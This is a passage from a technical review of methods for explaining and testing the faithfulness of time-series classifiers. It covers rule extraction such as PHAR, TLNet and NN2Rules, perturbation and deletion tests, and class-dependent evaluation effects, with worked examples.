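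Spinnato and colleagues tested LASTS against other explanation methods on 15 datasets and concluded that its explanations are faithful. The tree in LASTS learns only from synthetic series, so its agreement with the classifier on those series measures how well it imitates the classifier near one part of the decision boundary. Agreement could differ on recorded series, because an autoencoder reproduces them only approximately.

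### PHAR: from importance scores to intervals

*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) describes a method, PHAR, that turns numerical importance scores into rules. The scores come from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on variations of a series, and from SHAP, which divides the network's output among the time points using a formula from game theory. PHAR keeps the time points whose scores exceed a threshold. It then changes the values at those points at random, runs the network on the altered series, and finds a range for each point that preserves the predicted class. The resulting rule predicts that class when all of these points are within their ranges.

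PHAR can also merge rules from several explainers, including Anchor, an older method that searches for if-then rules directly. The "union" option pools all the conditions, "intersection" keeps only the time points that appear in every rule, "best" picks the rule with the highest confidence, and "lasso" uses a regression to discard conditions of little value.

The main score is confidence, which is how often the network puts a test series in the rule's class when the series satisfies the rule. Coverage is the share of all test series that satisfy the rule. Confidence uses the network's answers instead of the true labels, but it ignores every series that violates the rule. It also needs to be compared with a baseline, because if the network puts 90 percent of test series in one class, a rule that picks series at random has an expected confidence of 0.90 for that class.

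Mozolewski and colleagues used 43 public datasets, although not every explainer could run on all of them. The table gives medians for the 27 datasets on which they could compare these merging methods with unmerged rules:

| Rule | Confidence | Coverage | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged | 0.85 | 0.17 | 23.6 |
| Best | 0.97 | 0.11 | 27.5 |
| Union | 0.94 | 0.06 | 42.6 |
| Intersection | 0.83 | 0.16 | 6.1 |

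The two methods with the highest confidence had the lowest coverage. On the ten datasets where all three explainers ran, Anchor had a median confidence of 0.88 and coverage of 0.20, with about two conditions per rule. The SHAP rules had a median confidence of 0.94 and coverage of 0.09, with about seven conditions per rule. The differences in confidence and coverage between the two were not statistically significant.

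A rule's high confidence can mean little when the rule covers few series, as an example from the heartbeat dataset ECG200 shows. For heartbeat 21, the LIME rule has 36 conditions and the SHAP rule has 14, and both have a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. ECG200 contains 200 heartbeats and Mozolewski and colleagues set aside a quarter for testing, so a coverage of 0.02 is one heartbeat out of 50. That is almost certainly heartbeat 21 itself, because PHAR builds each rule around the series it explains. If so, the perfect confidence shows only that each rule agrees with the network on the heartbeat it was built to explain. Anchor's rule for the same heartbeat is more informative despite its lower confidence of 0.90. It has two conditions and a coverage of 0.20, so it covers ten heartbeats and matches the network on about nine of them.

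PHAR's own check on the ranges doesn't establish sufficiency either. It varies the cited values and keeps the rest of the series fixed, whereas a test of sufficiency would do the reverse. The rest varies only between the different test series a rule covers, so a rule that covers just one series is never tested for sufficiency.

### TLNet: a formula for a robot's behaviour

*Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2025) presents TLNet, a method for explaining a policy, which is a network that chooses a robot's actions. TLNet (a different system from TLINet) produces a weighted STL formula of the form "eventually the task is done, and always a constraint holds".

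Yuasa and colleagues recorded 500 runs of the trained policy and 500 runs of a robot that moves at random. TLNet discards predicates that behave almost identically in both sets, then trains a formula to tell the sets apart, repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. They tested TLNet in three simulated environments: a capture-the-flag game with five variants, a robot arm that pushes a block, and a navigation task. Its average accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 on the 20 percent of runs kept for evaluation.

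This accuracy is not an agreement rate. The formula has to recognise whether a run came from the policy or from random movement, so its score doesn't show whether it predicts the policy's actions. The baselines also scored almost the same with very different formulas. For the block-pushing task, the most frequent formulas were as follows:

| Method | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TLNet | Eventually the block is at the target, and always the grip is at the block or the block is at the target | 0.99 |
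| STONE, an earlier weighted network cut to its 3 or 5 largest weights | Always the block is at the target | 0.97 |
| Decision tree | Always the grip stays off the obstacle | 0.99 |

In plain logic, the STONE formula is false for any run in which the robot still has to push the block to the target. It can still score 0.97 because it treats "always" as a weighted average, as wSTL-NN does. Yuasa and colleagues also compared TLNet with an adapted version of the 2022 network by Li and co-authors. Their adaptation replaced the network's operators with these averages, so its output is no longer guaranteed to have the right sign.

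TLNet missed the constraint that the grip must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues suggest that the sampled runs contained too few such contacts, although the decision tree's formula consists only of that constraint. If random movement rarely breaks a constraint, the comparison does not favor including it, even when the policy actively avoids breaking it.

The choice of comparison runs made little difference in one test. When Yuasa and colleagues replaced random movement with runs that always took a capture-the-flag policy's least likely action, accuracy stayed at 0.95. But both kinds of run show poor play. A different policy that also plays well would be a harder comparison, because a formula such as "eventually the robot captures the flag" would be true of both policies.

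### Exact extraction from a small network

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) shows that rules can match a small network completely. Its program reads the network's weights instead of sampling its answers. The program relies on a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

For each neuron in the first layer, NN2Rules finds the combinations of feature values that switch it on or off. Within each combination, the neuron's output is either 0 or a weighted sum of its inputs. NN2Rules combines these cases to work out the next layer, and continues until it reaches the network's output, whose sign gives the class. In Lal and Mithal's example, a network classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from their colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The extracted rule, "ripe if it is red and either medium or big", matches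 the network on all six possible tomatoes.

Their experiments used networks with two hidden layers, of 6 and 3 neurons, on four tables of categorical data. The full rule lists agree with the networks on every possible input. Lal and Mithal also tested shorter lists, which leave out the rules that no training example satisfied:

| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Agreement of short list, all test data | Agreement of short list, network's errors |
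|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For Nursery, removing 38 of 280 rules barely changes the list's overall agreement with the network, but the list no longer reproduces almost half of the network's errors. The deleted rules describe cases absent from the training data, where a network is more likely to go wrong. A decision tree fitted to the network's answers, without using its internals, did better on the Nursery errors, with 87.5 percent agreement, and worse on the Cars errors, with 38.5 percent. These percentages are rough because they seem to be based on only about 32 errors for Nursery and 13 for Cars. The results still count against Lal and Mithal's conclusion that people can safely prune the lists, at least when the goal is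 to find out why a network fails.

The method doesn't extend to networks that take long series of real numbers as input. Lal and Mithal sort numerical features into three bins. Doing the same to the 96 values of an ECG200 heartbeat would give 3⁹⁶, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, possible inputs. Adult Income has only 108,864 possible inputs, and its full list has 12,802 rules. For anyone to be able to read the list for ECG200, the number of rules would have to grow far more slowly than the number of inputs.

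Without bins, simple interval rules usually cannot match the network exactly. Suppose a network tests whether two readings total more than 10. The boundary between its classes is a slanted line, while a rule such as "the first reading is above 4 and the second is above 6" describes a rectangle. No finite list of rectangles fits a slanted line exactly. A program could print the weighted sums instead, but each condition might then involve all 96 values.

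The number of cases also grows quickly with the size of the network. Nine ReLU neurons have at most 2⁹ = 512 on/off patterns, while a hundred have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The network that Mozolewski and colleagues explain contains LSTM units, which multiply signals by one another. It therefore isn't made of linear pieces, and the method does not apply to it.

### What a high agreement rate leaves open

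A surrogate rule can agree with a network on nearly every series and still miss the cases where the network outperforms a simple model. Suppose a rule classifies 90 of 100 series correctly in a two-class task, and the network gets the same 90 right plus 6 more. The two agree on those 90 and on the 4 that both get wrong, so their agreement rate is 94 percent, even though the rule misclassifies all 6 series that make the network more accurate.

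In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh found a similar effect in regression, where a model predicts a number. On medical insurance costs, a neural network reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 (1 is a perfect match) and an ordinary linear model reached 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions matched them with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but reached only 0.67 on the actual costs. The surrogate missed 8 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. This is close to the network's 0.09 advantage over the ordinary linear model, so the variation it missed could account for most of that advantage.

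He also trained a network on California house prices in middle-income areas. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in those areas and in the richest ones, with an $R^2$ of about 0.65. Its typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle-income areas but 0.086 smaller in the richest areas, a reversal that $R^2$ did not reflect. The surrogate can still describe the network's average behaviour well, but it is a poor guide to where the network succeeds or fails.

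A surrogate can also match the network while using different features, as the rule about light did in the office example. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that this can happen even when the surrogate and the network agree perfectly.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Using court records on about 32,000 defendants, the researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most often wanted.

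They also generated three sets of rules to explain this model and measured their agreement with it on held-out defendants. In an online study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
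| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender lowered agreement by at most 1.6 percentage points, because other features carry much of the same information. Trust rose from about one student in ten to at least seven in ten, even though the students were told in the instructions that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The groups had only about ten students each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Of six other students who could ask for different explanations, including how the model treated people of different races and genders, only one trusted it.

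Lakkaraju and Bastani built their explanations to mislead, but ordinary methods can also produce many different rules that fit equally well, because neighbouring values in a time series are strongly correlated. PHAR's LIME and SHAP rules for heartbeat 21 have identical scores, but one uses 36 time points, the other uses 14, and only one time point appears in both. PHAR chose the LIME rule because it breaks ties using a fixed order of explainers.

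### Rules that claim to hold only nearby

A local rule from LASTS or PHAR is meant to describe the network only near one series, so it is reasonable not to count failures elsewhere against it. However, "near" has no single meaning for a time series.

Take the series 2, 5, 3.5, 6, 4 at minutes 0 to 4, and a network that outputs "alarm" if the values at minutes 1 and 3 add up to more than 10. Here they add up to 11. Each of the following neighbourhoods contains only variations of this series, and each gives a different rule that agrees with the network on 100 percent of them:

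| How the neighbours vary | Rule |
|---|---|
| Every minute changes independently, by at most 0.4 | Always "alarm" |
| Only minute 1 changes, by at most 2 | "Alarm" if minute 1 is above 4 |
| Only minute 3 changes, by at most 2 | "Alarm" if minute 3 is above 5 |
| All minutes rise or fall together, by at most 2 | "Alarm" if minute 0 is above 1.5 |

The last rule uses minute 0, which the network ignores. If the value at every minute instead changes independently by up to 2, with all changes equally likely, the rule agrees with the network only 55 percent of the time, while always answering "alarm" would agree 72 percent of the time.

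A learned latent space can produce neighbours like those in the last row, because an autoencoder learns which values usually move together. The advantage is that the synthetic series resemble ones the network might receive. But if two minutes always move together in the neighbourhood, no rule fitted to it can show which one the network uses. *LOMATCE*, another method for explaining single decisions, changes segments of the series at random and gives more weight to neighbours close to the original. This can separate the two minutes, but it means running the network on series that may never occur.

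The range PHAR reports also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because PHAR varies each cited value only within a distance that its tuning process chooses. If the network's answer never changes within that distance, the reported range ends where the sampling stopped. In the example, if PHAR cited only minute 1 and varied it by up to 0.5, it would report a range from about 4.5 to 5.5, although the alarm continues down to 4 and has no upper limit.

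A rule about a short pattern may also fail on another series. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoLaX* that the same heartbeat spike can mean different things during exercise and at rest. Their method adjusts the importance of each pattern to the series as a whole. They tested it on synthetic data in which identical patterns mattered in some series but not in others. Its score for locating the patterns that mattered was on average 30 percent better than that of the strongest competing method.

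A local rule can avoid much of this trouble by stating its neighbourhood. For example, "alarm if minute 1 is above 4" could become "if only minute 1 changes, by at most 2, the network outputs 'alarm' whenever that minute is above 4". The second version is longer, but it is true of the network, and readers can see that it doesn't cover changes to minute 3.

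## How can one test whether a highlighted interval matters to the network?

One can test whether an interval matters by replacing its values and measuring how much the network's output changes. This perturbation test requires only running the network, and it works for an interval named in a formula as well as for a highlighted one. The main difficulty is choosing the replacement, because a time series has no value that stands for the absence of information.

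### The perturbation test

1. Run the network on the original series and record its score for the predicted class.
2. Mark the interval that the explanation cites.
3. Replace the values in that interval and record the new score.
4. Do the same with random intervals of equal length.
5. Go back to the original series, replace everything outside the cited interval, and record the score.

A large drop at step 3 is evidence that the interval is necessary, and a small drop at step 5 is evidence that it is sufficient. Neither is conclusive, because other replacement values could give a different result, and only a proof can cover all of them.

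Take the series 2, 5, 3.5, 6, 4 at minutes 0 to 4, and the network that outputs "alarm" if the values at minutes 1 and 3 add up to more than 10. Suppose its score for "alarm" is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_1 + x_3 - 10)}}$$

so that a score above 0.5 means "alarm". The original series scores 0.73. With 2 as the replacement value, the three intervals of three minutes give these scores:

| Interval | Score after replacing it | Score after replacing everything else |
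|---|---|---|
| Minutes 1 to 3 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Minutes 0 to 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Minutes 2 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Replacing any of the three intervals stops the alarm, because each contains minute 1 or minute 3. An explanation citing minutes 0 to 2 would therefore pass step 3. In step 5, only the interval from minute 1 to minute 3 preserves the alarm on its own.

Replacing random intervals shows how much accuracy the network loses from replacement alone. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, ran an early version of this test on ten datasets. They compared the effect of altering the time points that an explanation method ranked highest with the effect of altering the same number of random points. When they subtracted each chosen value from the maximum, simple convolutional networks lost an average of 0.46 on a normalised measure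 of accuracy with SHAP's points and 0.45 with random points. When they replaced short stretches with their own means, the losses were 0.29 and 0.10, so SHAP's ranking looks informative only with the second kind of replacement.

*NVExplain* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, tested explanations by replacing the past values they ranked as most important with the dataset mean. Attention weights did worse than random choices, passing this faithfulness check on 13.3 percent of forecasts for one dataset and 15.6 percent for another, compared with 17.3 and 17.0 percent for random choices.

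### The deletion curve and its area

Many explanation methods rank all the time points instead of marking one interval. For a ranking, the test replaces the top point, then the top two, and so on. If $x^{(k)}$ is the series of length $n$ with its top $k$ points replaced, the deletion curve and the area under it are

$$D(k) = s\big(x^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D(k-1) + D(k)}{2}$$

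A small area means that the score falls quickly. The alarm network gives the following curves:

| Points replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3, 1, 2, 4, 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Order 3, 2, 4, 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Average over random orders | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
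| Order 0, 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The ranking that puts minute 1 last is badly wrong, but the area under its curve is only 0.03 larger than the area for the correct ranking. Replacing minute 3 already brings the score close to zero, so replacing minute 1 afterwards can lower it only slightly.

An insertion curve catches this error. It starts from a fully replaced series and restores the original values in order of importance, so a large area under the curve indicates a good ranking. The correct ranking has an insertion area of 0.54, and the ranking that puts minute 1 last has 0.17. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, with 1 as the ideal score.

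Some versions of the test measure accuracy on the true labels instead of the network's score. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), for example, measures how fast accuracy falls, with random and reversed rankings as controls. The network's own score is a better measure of faithfulness because, when the network misclassifies a series, removing the evidence it relied on can correct the answer. Accuracy then rises even though the explanation is right.

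Averages over many series can also mislead. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, altered the top 15 percent of points chosen by one explanation method on synthetic data. The score dropped by 66 percent on average, but hardly moved on some series. They point out that the drop depends partly on how close a series is to the network's decision boundary, which is unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

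A formula is more specific than a highlight, so it needs a more specific test. Suppose the explanation of the alarm is "minute 3 is above 5". Replacing the value 6 with 2 shows that minute 3 matters, but not where the threshold is. If the value is 5.5 instead, the statement is still true, the score is 0.62 and the alarm continues. Lowering the value to 4.5 makes the statement false, and the score drops to 0.38, which stops the alarm. These two results support the threshold for this series.

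### Why time series are difficult to alter

The test assumes that changing important points has a large effect on the output and changing irrelevant ones has little. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) states this assumption, then checks such tests on data whose informative points are known. The assumption can fail for time series in several ways.

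**No replacement value is neutral.** Schlegel and colleagues and *XTSC-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for explanation methods, both give the example of a zero that indicates an anomaly. If a network outputs "sensor failure" whenever a reading falls below 1, replacing any interval with zeros changes the output, so every interval looks necessary.

*timeXplain* (2020) lists six replacements for the interval's values: zeros, the mean of all values in the dataset, the mean at each time point, two kinds of random noise, and a stretch from another series. Papadeas and colleagues also describe taking values from the average series of an "opposite" class, the one that scores lowest for the original prediction. These values are deliberately informative, so the test measures what separates those two classes and can't show whether the interval matters for telling the series from a third class.

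The choice of replacement doesn't always make much difference. Papadeas and colleagues tested four classifiers on five datasets, varying how they altered the series, which background values SHAP used and how they divided the series into segments. For most pairs of classifier and dataset, the scores changed little. The exceptions included one classifier on GunPoint and another on measurements of starlight, so a user would have to try several replacements to know whether the choice affects their own results.

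**Replacement creates jumps.** Suppose a network outputs "fault" if neighbouring values differ by more than 2, and a series stays at 5 throughout. Replacing any minute with 2 changes the output to "fault" because it creates a difference of 3 at the edge of the replacement. Altering scattered points creates more edges than altering one block, so the random intervals should match the cited one in length and shape. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) scores explanations in both ways, using mean values to replace either single points or whole stretches.

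**Neighbouring points carry the same information.** Suppose A and B are adjacent intervals on the same plateau of a signal. Let $u$ be 1 if the average in A is high and 0 otherwise, and define $v$ in the same way for B. A network computes

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8u + 8v - 4)}}$$

It gives the two intervals equal weight. With both high, the score is 1.00. Replacing either A or B alone with low values lowers the score by only 0.02, hardly different from the drop for an interval that the network ignores, but replacing both leaves a score of 0.02. Step 5 does better here, because either interval on its own preserves a score of 0.98.

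Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, also reduce the problem by averaging an interval's effect over all orders in which the intervals could be restored. A adds 0.96 if restored before B and 0.02 if restored after, so its Shapley value is 0.49, and B's is the same.

Some decisions don't depend on any single interval. If a network recognises a vibration by its frequency, it can still detect that frequency after a tenth of the series is replaced. *timeXplain* therefore also filters out bands of frequencies instead of stretches of time. To test whether order matters, Schlegel and colleagues reversed short stretches, which keeps every value but changes the sequence. Reversing the best-ranked stretches lowered convolutional networks' scores on the accuracy measure by 0.41, compared with 0.15 for random stretches. That suggests the networks were sensitive to order, although reversing a stretch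 also creates jumps at its ends.

### GRAIL: regenerating the missing region

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces a region of the signal with newly generated, realistic values. It divides a heartbeat into named parts, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the main chambers contract. It describes each part by features such as its level, trend and peak. To remove a part, it draws new features from a reference group, by default normal heartbeats. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves, then generates a segment that has those features and connects to the signal on either side. The importance scores are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for features grouped into regions.

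They compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on 20 to 100 series per dataset. The score was the rank correlation between the importance a method gave each region and the effect of removing it, where 1 means that the two orders match exactly. They removed regions both by regenerating them and by splicing in values that need not look realistic:

| Dataset | Regenerated: GRAIL | Regenerated: best other method | Spliced: GRAIL | Spliced: best other method |
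|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| Synthetic with extra facts | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Heartbeats (MIT-BIH and QT) | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Heartbeats (LUDB) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Engine sensor | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Semiconductor sensor | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.34 |

GRAIL had the highest score on every dataset with regenerated regions, but at least one other method beat it on every dataset with spliced regions. The table therefore contradicts Menadjiev and colleagues' claim that GRAIL "still wins on real data" under its competitors' kind of removal. They are right, though, that a method does well when the test removes regions in the same way as the method does, a danger they call "teaching to the test". *Don't Get Me Wrong* made the same observation about earlier scores. The table doesn't show which method describes the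 network best in general, because each half measures the response to a different change.

The test results also depend on the generator's assumptions about the data. On the synthetic data, replacing GRAIL's Gaussian process with a small neural generator lowered the score for regenerated regions from 0.66 to 0.61 and raised the score for spliced regions from −0.09 to 0.34. The explained network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the generator.

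Menadjiev and colleagues checked the generator directly, which is unusual. They compared how often real measurements should fall within its predicted ranges with how often they did, and the largest gap was 23 to 40 percentage points. The generator also fitted the synthetic data worse than the annotated heartbeats, yet GRAIL had one of its largest leads there. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that the regenerated series are realistic.

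Replacing an interval with realistic values can hide that the network uses it. Suppose a network reads only minute 3, and minutes 2 to 4 all have the value 5. A generator that fills in minute 3 from its neighbours will restore a value close to 5, so the output stays the same and minute 3 looks irrelevant. GRAIL lessens this problem by taking a region's main features from the reference group, although the replacement must still match the signal at the edges.

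In one of GRAIL's experiments, a network detected an enlarged heart muscle from a heartbeat signal and the patient's age and sex. Age was the most important input in 25 of the 40 cases, which replacing only intervals of the signal could not have revealed.

### GroupSegment-SHAP: removing several channels together

If two channels record nearly the same thing, replacing only one may leave the output unchanged. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore groups statistically dependent channels, then divides time into segments at the points where a group's behaviour changes. Each group within a segment is one unit, whose values are replaced together with the channels' means. In heart recordings with twelve channels, called leads, the method grouped neighbouring chest leads such as V2 and V3.

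They measured how much the network's prediction error grew as they replaced the most important values, so larger areas are better here:

| Dataset | GroupSegment-SHAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Human movement | 3.96 | 3.45 |
| Power transformer | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Heart recordings | 0.171 | 0.132 |
| Share prices | 0.0000594 | 0.0000370 |

On the transformer data, removing channel grouping reduced the area from 25.9 to 18.2, and replacing the adaptive segments with fixed-length ones reduced it to 23.3. Grouping therefore contributed more than adaptive segmentation.

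Kim and Park also built synthetic data in which they knew which values were relevant. Their method's overlap with those values averaged 0.40, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 for the next best method. They acknowledge that this comparison may favour their method, because the relevant patterns had the same group-and-segment form as the method's units.

The method still fills gaps with mean values, which can themselves act as a signal and can create jumps at the edges. Replacing those means with zeros or noise reduced the area on the transformer data by only 4 to 5 percent. However, in the GRAIL experiments, a reimplementation of GroupSegment-SHAP scored 0.45 on heartbeats with regenerated regions, while KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method, scored 0.66. GroupSegment-SHAP had easily beaten KernelSHAP in Kim and Park's tests, but these heartbeats had a single channel, so grouping channels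 could not help.

### TimeSAE: removing learned components

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, avoid cutting the series at all. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each series by a few active components from a large learned set and rebuilds the series from them. To test an explanation, they switch off the components it cites, rebuild the series, and run the original network $f$ on the result $\tilde{x}^-$:

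$$F = \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^-) \rVert^2$$

One component can represent a pattern that extends over the whole series, so this approach suits decisions based on shape or rhythm better than replacing an interval does. TimeSAE had the highest score on three of five datasets. An earlier method, CounTS, scored slightly higher on heartbeats (1.86 to 1.78) and on recordings of long jumpers (1.89 to 1.86).

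The formula has a weakness because it compares the rebuilt series with the original. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for the original series and 0.6 for the series rebuilt with every component. If switching off a component leaves the output at 0.6, that component has no effect, but $F$ is $(0.9 - 0.6)^2 = 0.09$. Comparing the rebuilt series with and without the component would correctly give 0.

Oublal and colleagues reduce this error by training the autoencoder to preserve the network's output when it rebuilds a series. On synthetic data, leaving out that part of the training lowered $F$ from 2.12 to 1.31. A bad reconstruction can also raise $F$, so $F$ alone doesn't show how well the training worked.

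### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by two conditions that also apply to time series. "Agreement" means that the explanation's scores predict how much a change to the input will alter the output, within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}| \le \xi$$

"Validity" means that the developers trained the model on altered inputs like those used in the test, or explicitly prepared it for them. Otherwise, the output may show how the model reacts to unfamiliar data instead of what it normally depends on.

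The language model Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for missing words because its training hides random parts of a text behind a special mask and has the model reconstruct them. Replacing a word with the mask later therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

Retraining a time-series network after removing the highlighted points would make the altered inputs resemble its training data. But as Wei and colleagues point out, the test would then evaluate the retrained network, not the one that made the decision. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues instead add altered series to the original training data in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022). Papadeas and colleagues left out the added noise, however, because it made classifiers other than deep networks less accurate.

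| Test | Validity: did the network train on the altered inputs? | Agreement: does the test compare predicted and observed effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or means in an ordinary network | No | Only their order |
| GRAIL | No, though the inputs are meant to look real | Only their order |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | No | Only their order |
| TimeSAE | No | No, it measures only the observed effect |
| Noise training by Turbé and colleagues | Yes, for similar noise | Only their order |

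None of these tests fully meets both conditions. Noise training comes closest on validity, but a network that has learned to handle noise may still produce odd outputs when given a flat line or a missing heartbeat. GRAIL could serve the purpose of the validity condition without special training if its regenerated series were indistinguishable from real ones, but the checks on its generator don't support that.

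Agreement also requires more than ranking the intervals correctly. In the plateau example, intervals A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.49, but removing only one of them lowers the score by 0.02. Reading the Shapley value as the effect of removing one interval therefore overestimates the drop by 0.47. The sum of the two values, 0.98, correctly predicts the drop from removing both. An explanation therefore has to state which changes its numbers predict.

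A developer could meet the validity condition by hiding random intervals during training and adding an input channel that marks the hidden points. The network would then be trained on a marker for missing data, much like the mask in Steerling-8B. A tester could hide the minutes named in a formula such as "the value stays above 3 from minute 5 to minute 10" without inventing any values for them. The training has to happen before the network goes into use, so this method can't help with explanations of existing networks.

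## How reliable are the tests of highlighted intervals?

The tests are only partly reliable. A perturbation test can give the same explanation method a high score for one class and zero for another, and changing the value that replaces the original points can reverse the result. Researchers can also plant the points that separate the classes in synthetic series and check whether an explanation highlights them. But a network may classify such series correctly without relying on the planted points.

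### Scores that depend on the class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examined five explanation methods on two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. They used four public datasets and 300 series from each class. In each series they replaced up to half of the time points, once starting with the points that the explanation ranked highest and once starting with the lowest. If $s^{\text{high}}_i$ and $s^{\text{low}}_i$ are the network's scores for its predicted class after $i$ steps in each order, the degradation score is

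$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(s^{\text{low}}_i - s^{\text{high}}_i\big)$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a ranking that does no better than its own reverse gets 0. To account for differences between classes, Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty. For two classes with average scores $\text{DS}_0$ and $\text{DS}_1$, the corrected score at full penalty is

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\text{DS}_1 - \text{DS}_0\big|$$

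When the classes are equally large, this is simply the lower of the two class averages, so both averages can be worked out from the published figures. The table does this for InceptionTime and occlusion, a method that masks parts of a series and records how the output changes:

| Dataset and replacement | Overall average | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zeros | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
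| FordB, zeros | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Wafer, zeros | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Wafer, random noise | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.42 |

On FordA, the average comes entirely from one class. On Wafer, the same explanations look good when values are replaced with zeros, but worse than a reversed ranking when they are replaced with noise. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes.

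Baer and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes. The alarm network from the previous section shows how this can make a correct explanation fail. It outputs "alarm" if minutes 1 and 3 add up to more than 10, and the series 2, 5, 3.5, 6, 4 sets it off. Lowering minute 3 from 6 to 4 gives a "no alarm" series. The network's score for its own answer is 0.73 in both cases, and an explanation that ranks minutes 3 and 1 highest is right about both. Replacing up to two minutes gives these degradation scores:

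| Replacement value | "Alarm" series | "No alarm" series |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.24 |
| 8 | −0.24 | 0.71 |

A low replacement value stops an alarm but makes a "no alarm" decision more certain. When the replacement value is 2, the average over the two series is 0.23 and the corrected score is −0.24, even though the explanation is perfect. The correction therefore reveals a gap between classes, but it does not show whether the explanation or the replacement caused the gap.

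Baer and colleagues also recommend reporting each class separately and using several replacements that push the network towards different classes. Using several replacements would solve the problem in the example. Searching for a single good replacement value helped much less in their experiments. Of the constants from −2 to 2, 0.5 often did best on the Ford datasets, but occlusion's corrected score on InceptionTime was still only 0.04 on FordB and 0.00 on FordA.

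Turbé and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) trained networks on altered series so that such inputs would be familiar. That might also reduce the class effect. A network that has seen many series with most of their information removed, half from each class, should learn to give each class about 0.5 when little evidence remains. Baer and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way, so their results don't test this.

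### Planted features

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, the same group then built series whose informative points they knew. Each series has 150 points of random noise with one feature added at a random position. The feature is a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. In four tasks the classes differ in the feature's height (1 or 2), and in the other four they differ in its length (30 or 60 points). ResNet and InceptionTime classified at least 90 percent of test series correctly, except that InceptionTime classified only 72 percent correctly when the classes were pulses of different heights.

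The researchers scored three explanation methods in two ways. For the perturbation score, they used the degradation score, replacing points with zeros or noise. The ground-truth score measured how well the highest-ranked points matched the planted feature, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

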